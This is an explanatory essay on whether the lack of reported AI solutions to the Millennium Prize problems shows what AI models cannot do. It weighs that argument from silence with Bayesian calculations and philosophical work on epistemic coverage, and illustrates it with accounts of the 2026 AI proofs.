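# Inferring What AI Models Cannot Do from the Absence of Reported Solutions to Famous Open Problems

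## The inference and the problems it concerns

An argument from silence is an inference that something did not happen or does not exist, drawn from the lack of any report of it. A well-known example comes from Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Adventure of Silver Blaze" (1892), in which a racehorse vanishes from its stable on Dartmoor and its trainer, John Straker, dies the same night. Sherlock Holmes points the police inspector to "the curious incident of the dog in the night-time". The inspector objects that the dog did nothing, and Holmes answers that this was the curious incident. The dog kept quiet while somebody led the horse out of the stable, so it must have known the visitor well, and Holmes identifies him as Straker.

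Holmes can draw a conclusion from the dog's silence only because dogs bark at strangers. Ned Hunter, the lad on guard that night, raised no alarm either, but his silence is not evidence of who came, because Straker had put opium in his supper and he would have slept through anybody's visit. The dog's silence rules out strangers but not anyone the dog knew, so Holmes needs other clues to identify Straker.

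Applied to AI, the argument starts from the lack of any report that a model has solved one of the great open problems of mathematics. The usual choice is the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million in 2000. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. If an AI model could solve a Millennium Prize problem, its developers or its users would by now have obtained a solution from it.
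2. If they had obtained a solution, they would have announced it, and the public would have heard.
3. The public has heard of no such solution.
4. Therefore, no AI model can solve a Millennium Prize problem.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic must dispute a premise. Premise 3 was true until 8 September 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that its AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem. Since then, the argument has been unsound in its general form. It can still be made about single problems, because premise 3 is true again if "a Millennium Prize problem" is replaced with "the Hodge conjecture". But OpenAI's agents had found their proof on 5 September, so for three days the conclusion was false while premise 3 was still true, because premise 2 was false.

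Premises 1 and 2 are generalisations about how people behave, so they are usually but not always true. With "probably would" in place of "would", the absence of a reported solution makes it less likely that a capable model exists, but does not rule it out. How much less likely depends on how reliable the generalisations are.

### Developers and enthusiasts

The phrase "its developers or its users" joins two groups of witnesses who are in a position to see different things.

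Developers have the strongest models and the most computing power, and they use internal models that they have not released. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the internal model behind the proof as significantly more capable than the company's GPT-6 Astra. Training began on 28 August and was still under way when the model produced the proof eight days later. Nobody outside the company could have tested it. Few outsiders could have paid for the computation either. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put its cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

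Enthusiasts, who range from amateurs with a subscription to professional mathematicians, are far more numerous, and most of them have good reason to talk. If a public model could prove the Hodge conjecture in an afternoon, everyone who had tried it would have to keep quiet for it to stay secret. Enthusiasts' silence is therefore decent evidence of what public models cannot do on ordinary budgets. It is not evidence about internal models. Enthusiasts would have said nothing on 6 September whether or not OpenAI had a proof, because they had no way of knowing. For the strongest models, the inference therefore depends on a handful of companies, each of which decides when to publish.

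The groups are not entirely separate. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, worked on related fluid equations for most of a year with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, using models from several developers, including OpenAI. Word of their progress leaked, and the rumour prompted OpenAI to start its own search. Still, both of the AI solutions to Millennium problems in 2026 came from people on a developer's staff, and a person who listened only to enthusiasts would have had no warning of either.

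### The seven problems

The institute's scientific advisory board chose the problems after consulting leading experts, and the institute announced them in Paris on 24 May 2000. The board looked for important classic questions that had resisted solution for many years, as the Clay Mathematics Institute explains in *The Millennium Prize Problems*. In rough terms they are:

- The Poincaré conjecture: any finite three-dimensional space without an edge, in which every loop can shrink to a point, is a three-dimensional sphere in all but shape.
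- The Riemann hypothesis: all the "non-obvious" zeros of a certain function, the zeta function, have real part 1/2, which would tightly limit how far the prime numbers stray from their average distribution.
- The Navier–Stokes problem: can a fluid that obeys the standard equations of fluid motion start out moving smoothly and reach infinite speed in a finite time?
- P versus NP: if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem, can it also quickly find one?
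- The Hodge conjecture: how much of the shape of the solution set of a system of algebraic equations can further algebraic equations describe?
- The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture: for a class of cubic equations in two variables (elliptic curves), counts of solutions in the arithmetic of remainders reveal how plentiful the solutions in fractions are.
- Yang–Mills existence and mass gap: do the quantum equations for the force that holds quarks together inside a proton define a consistent mathematical theory, and does its lightest particle have a mass above zero?

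People understandably use these problems as markers of what a model can do. The problems are famous, so anyone with a new model knows to try them; Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* calls them "math's biggest targets". They are also hard, and while they were open there was no published answer for a model to repeat from its training data. Each carries a prize with no time limit. A solution is also a proof, which other people can check, whereas a claim that a model gives wise advice could be disputed indefinitely.

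The prize is the weakest of these attractions. OpenAI spent more than $1 million on computing to solve a $1 million problem, then said that it did not intend to claim the money and that its aim was to report on the progress of its models. The award is also slow, because a solution must appear in a peer-reviewed journal and then go through a two-year review before the institute considers paying (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026). An unclaimed prize therefore does not show that a problem is still open.

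Checking has become much faster, largely thanks to Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. A person or machine writes the theorem and its proof as code, and the checker accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and established results. People must still make sure that the theorem in the code is the one they wanted, which is sometimes hard. For Navier–Stokes, the translation into Lean and the check took 17 hours, whereas mathematicians needed years to satisfy themselves about the Poincaré conjecture.

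### Where the problems stand in December 2026

In this argument, "silence" means that there is no verified public report, up to a stated date, of an AI system solving a given problem. As of early December 2026, three of the seven problems and half of another have no such report.

Grigori Perelman, a Russian mathematician, proved the Poincaré conjecture without AI in three papers posted online in 2002 and 2003. The Clay Mathematics Institute awarded him its Millennium Prize in March 2010, but he turned it down, partly because it left out Richard Hamilton, whose work the proof depended on.

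OpenAI's agents resolved Navier–Stokes by showing that the equations can break down. Their proof describes a fluid that starts at rest and feels only a smooth force, yet develops a vortex whose speed grows without bound. The practical consequences are slight, and Freiberger (2026) notes in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* that aeroplanes will still fly. 陳 (2026) reports in *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* that some critics regard the specially designed force as a loophole, but the official wording of the problem allows such a force, so the result settles the question the institute posed. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a proof for the case with no outside force.

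On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced in about six weeks of work with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was written entirely in Lean, and the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it the next day. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and predicts an arduous effort to understand the proof in human terms.

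The Yang–Mills prize requires proofs that the theory exists and that it has a mass gap. Only the first has been proved. OpenAI announced the existence proof on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Its model had produced the argument on 9 September, according to the Chinese reporter 张 (2026) in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians led by the Nobel laureate David Gross then examined it. One member, Arthur Jaffe, wrote the official statement of the problem with Edward Witten (Mravinc, *Millennium Problems*, 2013). Douglas, Gross and colleagues report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the committee thought OpenAI's formal theorem slightly too weak to count as Yang–Mills theory and devised stricter tests, which the submission passed.

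P versus NP is also open, although in October OpenAI's system disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a closely related and widely held assumption about how long a computer must take to decide whether a logical formula can be made true. A faster method for that task can still be too slow to count as quick in the sense of P versus NP, so the disproof does not settle that problem. 陳 reports that OpenAI has partial results on the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. Nobody has announced a full solution to either.

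### Silence and ignorance

The appeal to ignorance, a fallacy that closely resembles the argument from silence, treats a claim as false because nobody has proved it, or as true because nobody has disproved it. An example is "Nobody has shown that a model can prove the Hodge conjecture, so no model can." As it stands, this argument does not support its conclusion.

The fallacy is to treat a missing report as evidence without a reason to expect one. A dry pavement is good evidence that it has not rained, because rain wets pavements. For the Hodge conjecture, the equivalent would be evidence that a developer had set a strong model to work on it and would have published a proof. Some such evidence exists. In September OpenAI tried its internal model on every Millennium problem then open, but it soon moved agents off the others to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. The lack of a reported proof of the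 Hodge conjecture is therefore some evidence that the model could not find one, but much weaker evidence than a thorough, failed search would be.

People also make the opposite mistake of treating silence as evidence that something is hidden. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage on the West Coast was the most ominous sign in the whole situation, because it suggested that saboteurs were waiting for their moment. Someone who hears nothing about P versus NP and concludes that a laboratory must be hiding a proof makes the same mistake. A laboratory would be quiet whether it had a secret proof or no proof at all, so silence alone is no reason to think it has one.

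### The reporting chain

Five steps, which make up the reporting chain, must succeed before the public learns that a model can solve a problem. If any of them fails, the public hears the same thing it would if no model could solve it.

1. Attempt: somebody puts the problem to the model, in earnest and with enough computing power.
2. Success: the model produces a correct proof. A model that is able to find one may still miss it on a given try, or need better prompts and tools than it got.
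3. Recognition: somebody establishes that the proof is correct and that it proves the right statement.
4. Announcement: the people who hold the proof make it public.
5. Reception: the news reaches the person who is drawing the inference. A reader whose latest source dates from August 2026 will still find silence about Navier–Stokes.

The Navier–Stokes proof was found, checked, published and reported within a week. OpenAI launched its agents on 1 September, and the agents had a proof on the 5th. The Lean check was complete on the 6th. OpenAI published the proof on the 8th, and Scientific American reported it the same day.

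## How far silence should move a belief

Silence is evidence that no capable model exists only if silence is less likely when such a model exists than when none does. Someone who would expect silence either way learns nothing from it. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much the belief should change.

### The calculation

Let C be the claim that some AI model can solve a given problem, and let S be the fact that the person drawing the inference has heard of no verified solution by an AI. Then

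P(C | S) = P(S | C) × P(C) / [P(S | C) × P(C) + P(S | not C) × P(not C)]

where the bar means "given". P(C), the prior, is the probability that the person gave to capability before considering the silence. P(C | S), the posterior, is the probability they should give it afterwards. The rule is easier to use with odds (a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25):

odds after = odds before × P(S | C) / P(S | not C)

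The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the silence if a capable model exists divided by its probability if none does. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, and a ratio near 0 reduces it to almost nothing.

The denominator, P(S | not C), is practically 1, because if no model can solve the problem, there is no AI solution to report. Mistaken proofs and hoaxes will still circulate, but only a verified report ends the silence. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1 − r, where r is the probability that a report would have arrived if a capable model existed.

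A report arrives only if all five steps of the reporting chain succeed, so r is a product:

r = P(attempt) × P(success) × P(recognition) × P(announcement) × P(reception)

Each factor is a probability given that a capable model exists and the earlier steps succeeded. P(recognition), for instance, is the chance that someone confirms that a proof is correct once a model has produced it. The condition matters because the steps are linked. A company that has spent millions of dollars on a search will probably also pay to check the results.

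The two cases below use invented figures. Both start from a prior of 20% and assume that you would certainly hear about any published solution, so hearing nothing means that nobody has published one.

| | Half-hearted search | Determined search |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Success | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Recognition | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Announcement | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Reception | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of a report (r) | 0.228 | 0.796 |
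| Likelihood ratio (1 − r) | 0.772 | 0.204 |
| Belief in capability after silence | 16% | 5% |

In the half-hearted case, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.772 = 0.193, so somebody who thought there was a 20% chance that a model could do it would lower that to about 16%. None of the four figures in that column looks terrible on its own, but multiplied together they mean that a capable model would go unreported more than three times in four. In the determined case, the odds fall to 0.051, a probability of about 5%.

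The prior still matters a good deal. With the same likelihood ratios, a person who began at 60% would end at 54% after the half-hearted search and at 23% after the determined one, and 23% is too high to justify saying that no model can solve the problem.

A report would move the belief much further than silence does. In the half-hearted case, a person at 20% should give a report only a 4.6% chance (0.2 × 0.228), but a verified report would take them to 100%. The other 95.4% of the time, they hear nothing and drop to 16%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 20%, because nobody can consistently expect their belief to rise or fall on average.

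### The weakest step

Because r is a product of numbers no greater than 1, it cannot exceed the smallest of them, so the likelihood ratio cannot fall below 1 minus that number. In the half-hearted case, the smallest number is 0.5, for the success step. Even if every other step were perfect, the ratio would be 0.5 and the belief would fall only to 11%.

Improving a weak step therefore strengthens the argument more than improving a strong one. Raising recognition in that column from 0.95 to 1, say by checking every proof in Lean, changes the final figure from 16.2% to 16.0%, while raising success from 0.5 to 1 would bring it down to 12%. The steps that already work well, such as the speed of computer checking and the eagerness of companies to advertise, have the most visible evidence but the least room for improvement.

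The success figure is the chance that at least one of all the attempts works. This may be far higher than the chance that any single attempt works, which researchers can measure on problems with known answers.

### Several witnesses

If ten teams have tried a problem and none has reported a solution, the probabilities of their silence multiply, provided that the teams fail independently. If each team has a 0.228 chance of reporting a solution with a capable model, as in the half-hearted column, the probability that all ten stay silent is 0.772 to the tenth power, or about 0.075. A 20% belief that the model is capable would then drop to about 2%, which makes ten half-hearted searches better evidence than one determined search.

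Suppose instead that the only capable model is an internal one, and that there is a 30% chance its developer has released it. If the developer has not, all ten teams are using models that cannot solve the problem, so all ten fail. The probability of silence is now 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.075, or about 0.72, and the belief falls only to 15%. Adding a million more teams would lower it only to about 14.9%.

Most enthusiasts use the same few public models, so if one of those models cannot prove the Hodge conjecture, everyone who asks it will fail for the same reason. The developers are fewer but more independent, since each has its own internal model. But they also watch one another. OpenAI took up Navier–Stokes because of a rumour, so the attempts came in a cluster. If nobody is rumoured to be close to solving a problem, it may get no serious attempt from any developer, and then silence from five companies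 is only slightly stronger evidence than silence from one.

Dellsén (2017), in *Realism and the absence of rivals*, draws a similar lesson about scientific theories. Dellsén argues that when a theory has no known rival, the probability that an equally good one exists but nobody has thought of it depends on how the scientific community works and how long it has had to find one. If a thousand scientists share the same training and hunches, their failure to find a rival is weaker evidence that none exists than if they had searched independently.

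### Absent evidence

People who distrust arguments from silence often fall back on a motto: absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, used it in 2002 about the failure of United Nations inspectors to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The astronomer Carl Sagan used it about intelligent life on other planets. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that the motto is false under three conditions:

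- The person is not already certain that the thing exists.
- The evidence is more probable if the thing exists than if it does not.
- The person takes into account everything else they know.

In Stephens's example, bears leave tracks in the snow outside a cabin, so a person who looks outside and finds none has evidence that no bear has visited. But if a friend staying in the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, there will be none whether or not a bear came by, and their absence shows nothing. Similarly, if a developer hid every important result, the absence of reported solutions would show nothing about what its models can do. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* models such cases as networks of probabilities and treats a source's silence as often the result of a conflict between what the source wants people to believe and outside limits on what it can say.

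Stephens restricts the analysis to people who search, because a person who never looks out of the window also sees no tracks. This is a little too strict for AI and mathematics. A newspaper reader doesn't need to search for proofs of the Hodge conjecture, because journalists would report the news. The second condition, that a report must be more probable if a capable model exists, is enough by itself. It does require somebody to have searched, and in the reporting chain that is whoever set the model to work.

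Stephens proves that silence lowers the probability of existence, but not by how much, and notes that Bayesians disagree about how to measure the strength of evidence. The half-hearted search lowers a prior of 20% by four percentage points and a prior of 60% by six, so if strength is measured by the change in probability, the same silence is stronger evidence for the person with the higher prior. The likelihood ratio is 0.772 for both. It measures only the effect of the silence, so people who disagree about the prior can still agree on it.

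Brewer (2024), in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, disputes the view that a report must be very likely before its absence counts as evidence. Brewer attributes this view to philosophers who treat the matter in terms of probability, and objects that it cannot make sense of geology and the other sciences of the deep past. Most traces of ancient events have vanished, so geologists rarely expect to find any particular one, yet they argue from missing traces all the time. In Brewer's account they are entitled to, because such an argument directs them to the assumptions they should investigate next. This is a good objection to a rule that ignores a missing report unless its probability was above some threshold, but it does not apply to the calculation above, which gives some weight to the absence of a report with a probability of 0.228. Brewer's advice is still useful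 for open problems. Somebody puzzled by the silence about the Hodge conjecture would do better to find out who has tried to solve it, and with what, than to refine their estimate of how much the silence should count.

A person may also lack any good argument that a model could produce a solution, as well as any report that one has. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove that failing to find a good argument for a hypothesis can lower its probability. Their theorem applies to someone who is unsure how many good arguments exist. It assumes that the more there are, the more probable the hypothesis is and the less likely the person is to miss them all. It also assumes that, once the number is fixed, failing to find any makes no further difference to the hypothesis's probability.

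Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that there are no good arguments for a hypothesis or that there are three. They would give the hypothesis a probability of 10% if there were none and 70% if there were three, so their overall probability is 40%. They look for arguments and find none, knowing that if there were three, they would have a 40% chance of missing them all. The probability that there are no good arguments rises from 50% to 71%, and the probability of the hypothesis falls from 40% to 27%.

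Eva and Hartmann raise the objection that their own result works equally well in reverse. Nobody has produced a good argument that a model can prove the Hodge conjecture, or that no model can. A person who counts only the first of these gaps is guilty of what they call "selective epistemic vision". They reply that in some cases only one side could ever have arguments of its own. Their example, borrowed from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, is that the proof that green goblins do not exist is normally just the lack of any reason to think that they do.

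Model capability is a case of this kind, or nearly so. A single proof would show that a model can prove the Hodge conjecture, but it is hard to see what would demonstrate that no model can, since a failed attempt always leaves open that a better prompt or another month of computing would have worked. The lack of a proof of incapability is therefore about equally probable whether or not a model can prove the conjecture. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it does not cancel out the lack of a reported solution. It would be selective, though, to count the lack of a reported solution and ignore good arguments for capability, such as a model's success on a neighbouring problem or its partial results on this one.

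### How complete the record is

Psychologists have studied what makes arguments of this sort convincing to ordinary people. In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) start with drug testing. They define a test's *sensitivity* as the chance that it finds a toxic effect when the drug is toxic, and its *selectivity* as the chance that it finds none when the drug is harmless. With a sensitive test, "no toxic effects have turned up, so the drug is safe" is a reasonable argument. The textbook fallacy "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" instead infers that something exists from a lack of disproof. They attribute the weakness of the ghost argument to the insensitivity of tests for ghosts and the low prior probability that ghosts exist, not to its form, because arguments of the same form can be reasonable elsewhere.

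The world's search for AI proofs can be treated as such a test. Its selectivity is practically 1, because verified reports of solutions do not turn up when no model is capable. Its sensitivity is r. Hahn and colleagues' formula for the reliability of a negative result gives an 84% probability that no model is capable in the half-hearted case and 95% in the determined one, which are the earlier answers subtracted from 100%. They also show that, for a person who starts at 50%, a positive result is more trustworthy than a negative one whenever selectivity is higher than sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. Both conditions hold here, so a verified report of a proof is more trustworthy evidence than a long silence.

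Sensitivity depends partly on how complete the records are. Hahn and colleagues imagine asking the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming and being told that Smith has not said no. That means nothing if nobody has answered the invitation yet, but confidence that Smith is coming should rise with the number of replies, reaching certainty once everybody has answered. Philosophers call a record *epistemically closed* when whatever it leaves out is false, as with a train timetable that lists every stop, and the picnic example shows that closure comes in degrees.

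In a test of the idea, 72 undergraduates at Cardiff University rated arguments drawn from a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable. They rated arguments from silence as weaker than direct statements in all four settings, but the size of the difference varied. When the catalogue did not list a book as missing, the students were fairly willing to infer that it was on the shelf (6.2 on a scale from 0 to 10). They were less willing to infer that a book was not there when the catalogue did not list it as present (4.0). The ratings are evidence of how people judge such arguments, not of whether they judge well. Still, the students were plainly responding to the source and content of the arguments as well as their form.

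AI developers have mostly reported neither successes nor failures on the remaining Millennium problems. If a developer published the details of a long, failed search for a proof of the Hodge conjecture, that would be a negative result, but it would be a mistake to treat a developer's silence as a report of failure.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

The calculation so far has assumed that news of a solution reaches everyone. Goldberg (2011), in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*, examines when people are entitled to make the common inference stated in the title. Goldberg uses the term "epistemic coverage" for the situation in which a person's community is disposed to find out and pass on truths of a certain kind, so that the person can rely on its silence. Gerken (2012), in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, quotes Goldberg's description of somebody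 who comes to disbelieve a claim p "on the grounds that if p were true one would have heard about ...".

Goldberg sets five conditions, which Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list by name. In plain terms:

1. Source existence: somebody in the community makes it their business to report on matters of this kind.
2. Reliable coverage: that source would find out about such a thing and report it accurately.
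3. Sufficient interval: enough time has passed for it to do so.
4. Silence: the person has heard no such report.
5. Receptivity: the person would have come across a report if there had been one.

All five concern whether news of an event gets through, not whether anybody tried to bring the event about. Coverage is therefore much better evidence that no AI *has* solved a problem than that no AI *could*. In the earlier half-hearted case, the chance that a model has produced a correct proof is 6% before considering the silence (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5) and 1.5% after. The probability of capability falls only from 20% to 16%, because most of that 16% is the chance that a capable model exists but nobody has used it properly. With the determined search, the chance that there is an unreported proof falls from 17% to 1.4%, and the chance of capability falls to 5%. A reader can be nearly sure in both cases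 that nobody is sitting on a proof, but should be less sure after the half-hearted search that the models are incapable of one.

Pedersen and Kallestrup combine Goldberg's first three conditions into one and compare the result with the principle that the claim "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. With good coverage, for a high proportion of claims of a certain kind, a person who relies on a source has evidence for the claim if and only if it is true. They show that where this holds, lacking good enough evidence to believe a claim is itself good enough evidence to disbelieve it, contrary to the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

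An argument from silence relies on only one direction of their principle, that if the claim were true, there would be evidence of it. The other direction, from evidence to truth, can fail without much harm to the argument. In December 2012, for example, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* accidentally published an obituary of the elder George Bush, who was alive. A premature announcement of an AI proof would be the same sort of error. It would mislead people for a while but would not make them less likely to hear about a real proof.

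The principle has two more serious limits. First, it concerns a high proportion of claims, not each one, so silence from a source with an excellent record can still leave plenty of doubt about a claim that was very likely to begin with. If a source reports 95% of events of a certain kind, and a person was 90% sure beforehand that one had taken place, its silence should leave them 31% sure. Second, Pedersen and Kallestrup note that the principle may be too much to hope for in arithmetic, because of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. If a consistent set of axioms is rich enough for arithmetic and a computer could list them, some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor disproved from them. So the lack of a proof does not show that a mathematical statement is false. This does not weaken the argument about AI, which concerns whether somebody's model has found a proof, but it does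 mean that the argument does not justify the further inference, which people sometimes make, that the Hodge conjecture is probably false because not even AI systems have proved it.

Kallestrup (2016), in *Knowing from not knowing*, holds that a person can gain knowledge from ignorance if they know independently that they would have heard of the event had it happened. The obvious support for that condition is the past record, such as the same-day news of the Navier–Stokes proof, but this record includes only solutions that somebody announced. It is good evidence that news spreads quickly after an announcement, but it doesn't show how often solutions go unannounced.

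In *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, Catherine Hundleby (2021) treats the conditional as a move in a conversation. She argues that Goldberg's coverage is a special case of the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton's idea that people may treat a question as closed when they have followed the proper norms for ending an argument about it. "We would have heard" ends an argument with very little discussion. If a friend says that an AI has solved P versus NP, and both people accept that the news would be everywhere, they can dismiss the claim. The dismissal rests on a shared assumption, so either person can reopen the question by challenging it. The friend might point out that OpenAI had its argument for the existence of Yang–Mills theory for 47 days before announcing it, and that neither of them heard about it in that time.

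### Three people and the Hodge conjecture

Whether Goldberg's conditions hold depends on who is asking. Suppose that on 5 December 2026 a mathematician, a newspaper reader and an employee of an AI company each wonder whether an AI has proved the Hodge conjecture, and none of them has heard any news of a proof.

The mathematician works in algebraic geometry, the field to which the conjecture belongs, and has many sources, including colleagues, seminars, online preprints and the people who maintain Lean's library. Coverage of public work is excellent because specialists would quickly check any proof. They also pick up rumours, as the leak about Buckmaster and Alpöge shows. The interval is the weakest condition. A few days are enough for news of public work to arrive, but if 47 days were a typical delay for a company, the mathematician's silence would cover proofs found up to about the middle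 of October and give little assurance about November. As for the silence condition, the mathematician has heard plenty about AI and the Hodge conjecture, including OpenAI's partial results and probably some bad proofs, but has the training to see that none of it amounts to a solution. There is little doubt about receptivity.

The newspaper reader depends on journalists, who depend in turn on mathematicians and companies. This works well for a Millennium problem but less well for lesser results. In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Neil Levy (2026) makes a similar point about science in general. He argues that a layperson could not dismiss a video claiming that the Santorini volcano erupted around 2500 BCE, rather than between 1627 and 1600 BCE, on the grounds that a change in expert opinion would have made the news, because it might well not have. A reader who would certainly hear about a proof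 of the Hodge conjecture could easily miss the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, although specialists consider it a major result. News also reaches the reader a day or so later than it reaches a mathematician. And the reader may be unsure whether a solution has been reported at all, having seen a headline about "half" of a Yang–Mills solution and not known what to make of it.

Receptivity varies most among readers. *Inference about absence* describes how a person notices that there is no glass of water on their desk. They infer the absence from failing to see a glass and believing that they would have seen one if it had been there, which is a belief about their own eyesight and attention. The newspaper reader needs a similar belief about their own reading habits, and it is false if they skip the science pages or have spent a fortnight offline. If reception is lowered from 1 to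 0.3 for the determined search in the table, the probability of a report that reaches this reader is 0.239. Silence then lowers their belief from 20% to 16%, no more than it would after the half-hearted search.

The employee has the best source of the three, but it covers only their own company. If that company had a proof, they might know within hours, unless the company restricted the news to a small team. They know little more about other companies than the mathematician does. On 6 September, an Anthropic employee who inferred from the lack of news that nobody had solved Navier–Stokes would have been wrong, because OpenAI's proof had just passed its Lean check. Unlike the other two, the employee may have first-hand knowledge of an attempt. If they watched their company's strongest model work on the Hodge conjecture for a month and fail, they no longer need to rely on silence for that model.

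An insider can also easily overrate their coverage. Levy stresses that coverage depends on how reliable a person's surroundings are, not how reliable they seem. Two people can reason the same way and feel equally confident even if only one of them is covered.

### Bubbles and dogmatism

A community can pass on news quickly and still leave some of it out. *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2020) distinguishes two ways this happens. In an epistemic bubble, relevant voices are missing, perhaps by accident. In an echo chamber, members have learned to distrust outside voices, so they may hear those voices but ignore them. *The myth of the good epistemic bubble* (Sheeks, 2023) quotes Nguyen's fuller definition of a bubble as a structure with "inadequate coverage through a process of exclusion by omission", which makes the link with Goldberg explicit.

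The two cause errors at different points in the argument. A forum of hobbyists who test public chatbots on hard problems may be an excellent source on what those chatbots can do. But if nobody there follows research mathematics, its members could have gone through the middle of September without learning about Navier–Stokes. That is a bubble, which lowers the chance of reception, and one link to the news would fix it. Now suppose a group is convinced that every AI company announcement is advertising. Its members heard about Navier–Stokes on 8 September but did not believe it. For them the silence continues because they do not accept any report as verified, so more links will not help.

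In *Arguments from Ignorance, Coverage, and Bubbles* (*Informal Logic*, 2026), Patrick Bondy takes up Hundleby's comparison of Goldberg and Walton to explore the uses and limits of "I would have heard" arguments, especially inside bubbles. He connects these arguments with the dogmatism paradox, which the philosopher Saul Kripke first proposed. If I know that something is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, and I should avoid being misled. So it seems that once I know something, I may ignore all the evidence against it, which is absurd.

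An argument from silence can lead into this trap. A man concludes from years of silence that no AI can solve a Millennium problem. When his sister tells him that one has, he replies that it cannot be true because he would have heard, even though he has just heard it from her. This reply is especially damaging if he is in a bubble. People from outside may be the only ones who can bring him the news, and he dismisses them because his usual sources have not mentioned it.

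Knowledge can be lost, which resolves the paradox. The man may have been entitled to his conclusion on yesterday's evidence, but his sister's report is new evidence, and he has to weigh it before he can go on claiming to know. He can do this with the odds formula. Suppose that silence after a determined search has left him thinking there is a 5% chance that a capable model exists. If she is repeating a vague rumour, which would be perhaps twice as likely to reach him if a capable model existed, he should raise that to about 10%, and he can reasonably wait for the morning paper. If she shows him a proof that has passed a check in Lean and that several mathematicians have confirmed, the report may be 500 times as likely if a capable model exists, and he should raise the 5% to about 96%.

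## Whether anyone has tried hard enough

The first two steps of the reporting chain, attempt and success, depend on who has tried, with which models, and for how long. Companies rarely publish these details, but OpenAI did for its Navier–Stokes proof.

### OpenAI's search in September 2026

On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that somebody had resolved two Millennium Prize problems. Their new internal model had been in training for four days and was already outperforming earlier models on the company's tests. They ran it on all six Millennium problems then open, a few other important problems and some easier ones.

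The model ran as many agents, copies that each work through a task on their own. According to OpenAI, the agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Different groups received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the fluid always keeps moving smoothly, and others tried to prove that it can break down. Trying both was sensible, because someone who asked only for a proof that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth would not have got one from even the best model. Alpöge and Buckmaster showed in November that such a fluid does not always stay smooth.

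One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow slowly. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can break down with no outside force. This surprised the researchers, who decided Navier–Stokes was now their best prospect. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof to build on. Partway through, they also switched to a further-trained version of the model, and they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to share each group's most useful ideas with the others. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had about 10,000 agents running at once.

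The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. That time covers the whole search, so if the Euler agents were among the first to start, the concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes took less than two days.

The agents wrote about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes, or roughly 13 million for each of the 10,000 agents. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and companies charge for their models by the token. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run, but the estimate fits Sébastien Bubeck's figure of several million dollars.

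The agents also had a well-developed method to start from. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had spent years building breakdowns out of an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution on its own. But their method needed an outside force that was too rough to meet the official conditions. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's proof and the work of Buckmaster and Alpöge both relied heavily on this method, and that the remaining task was to make the force smooth. A problem without such a well-developed method could easily need more than 130 billion tokens, even from the same model.

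### The problems that lost their agents

The other five Millennium problems got much less attention than Navier–Stokes. About 170 billion tokens went to all the problems on OpenAI's list except Navier–Stokes. If those five had received all of these tokens, they would have averaged 34 billion each, about a quarter of what Navier–Stokes took. Their true average was lower, because some of the tokens went to other problems on the list.

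A failed search is weaker evidence that a model is incapable when it uses fewer tokens. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model capable of proving the Hodge conjecture would have a 60% chance of doing so with 130 billion tokens, and that every token is equally likely to bring success. With 34 billion tokens, its chance would be only 21%. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model was capable should lower that estimate to 9% if the 130-billion-token search fails, but only to 16% if the 34-billion-token search fails.

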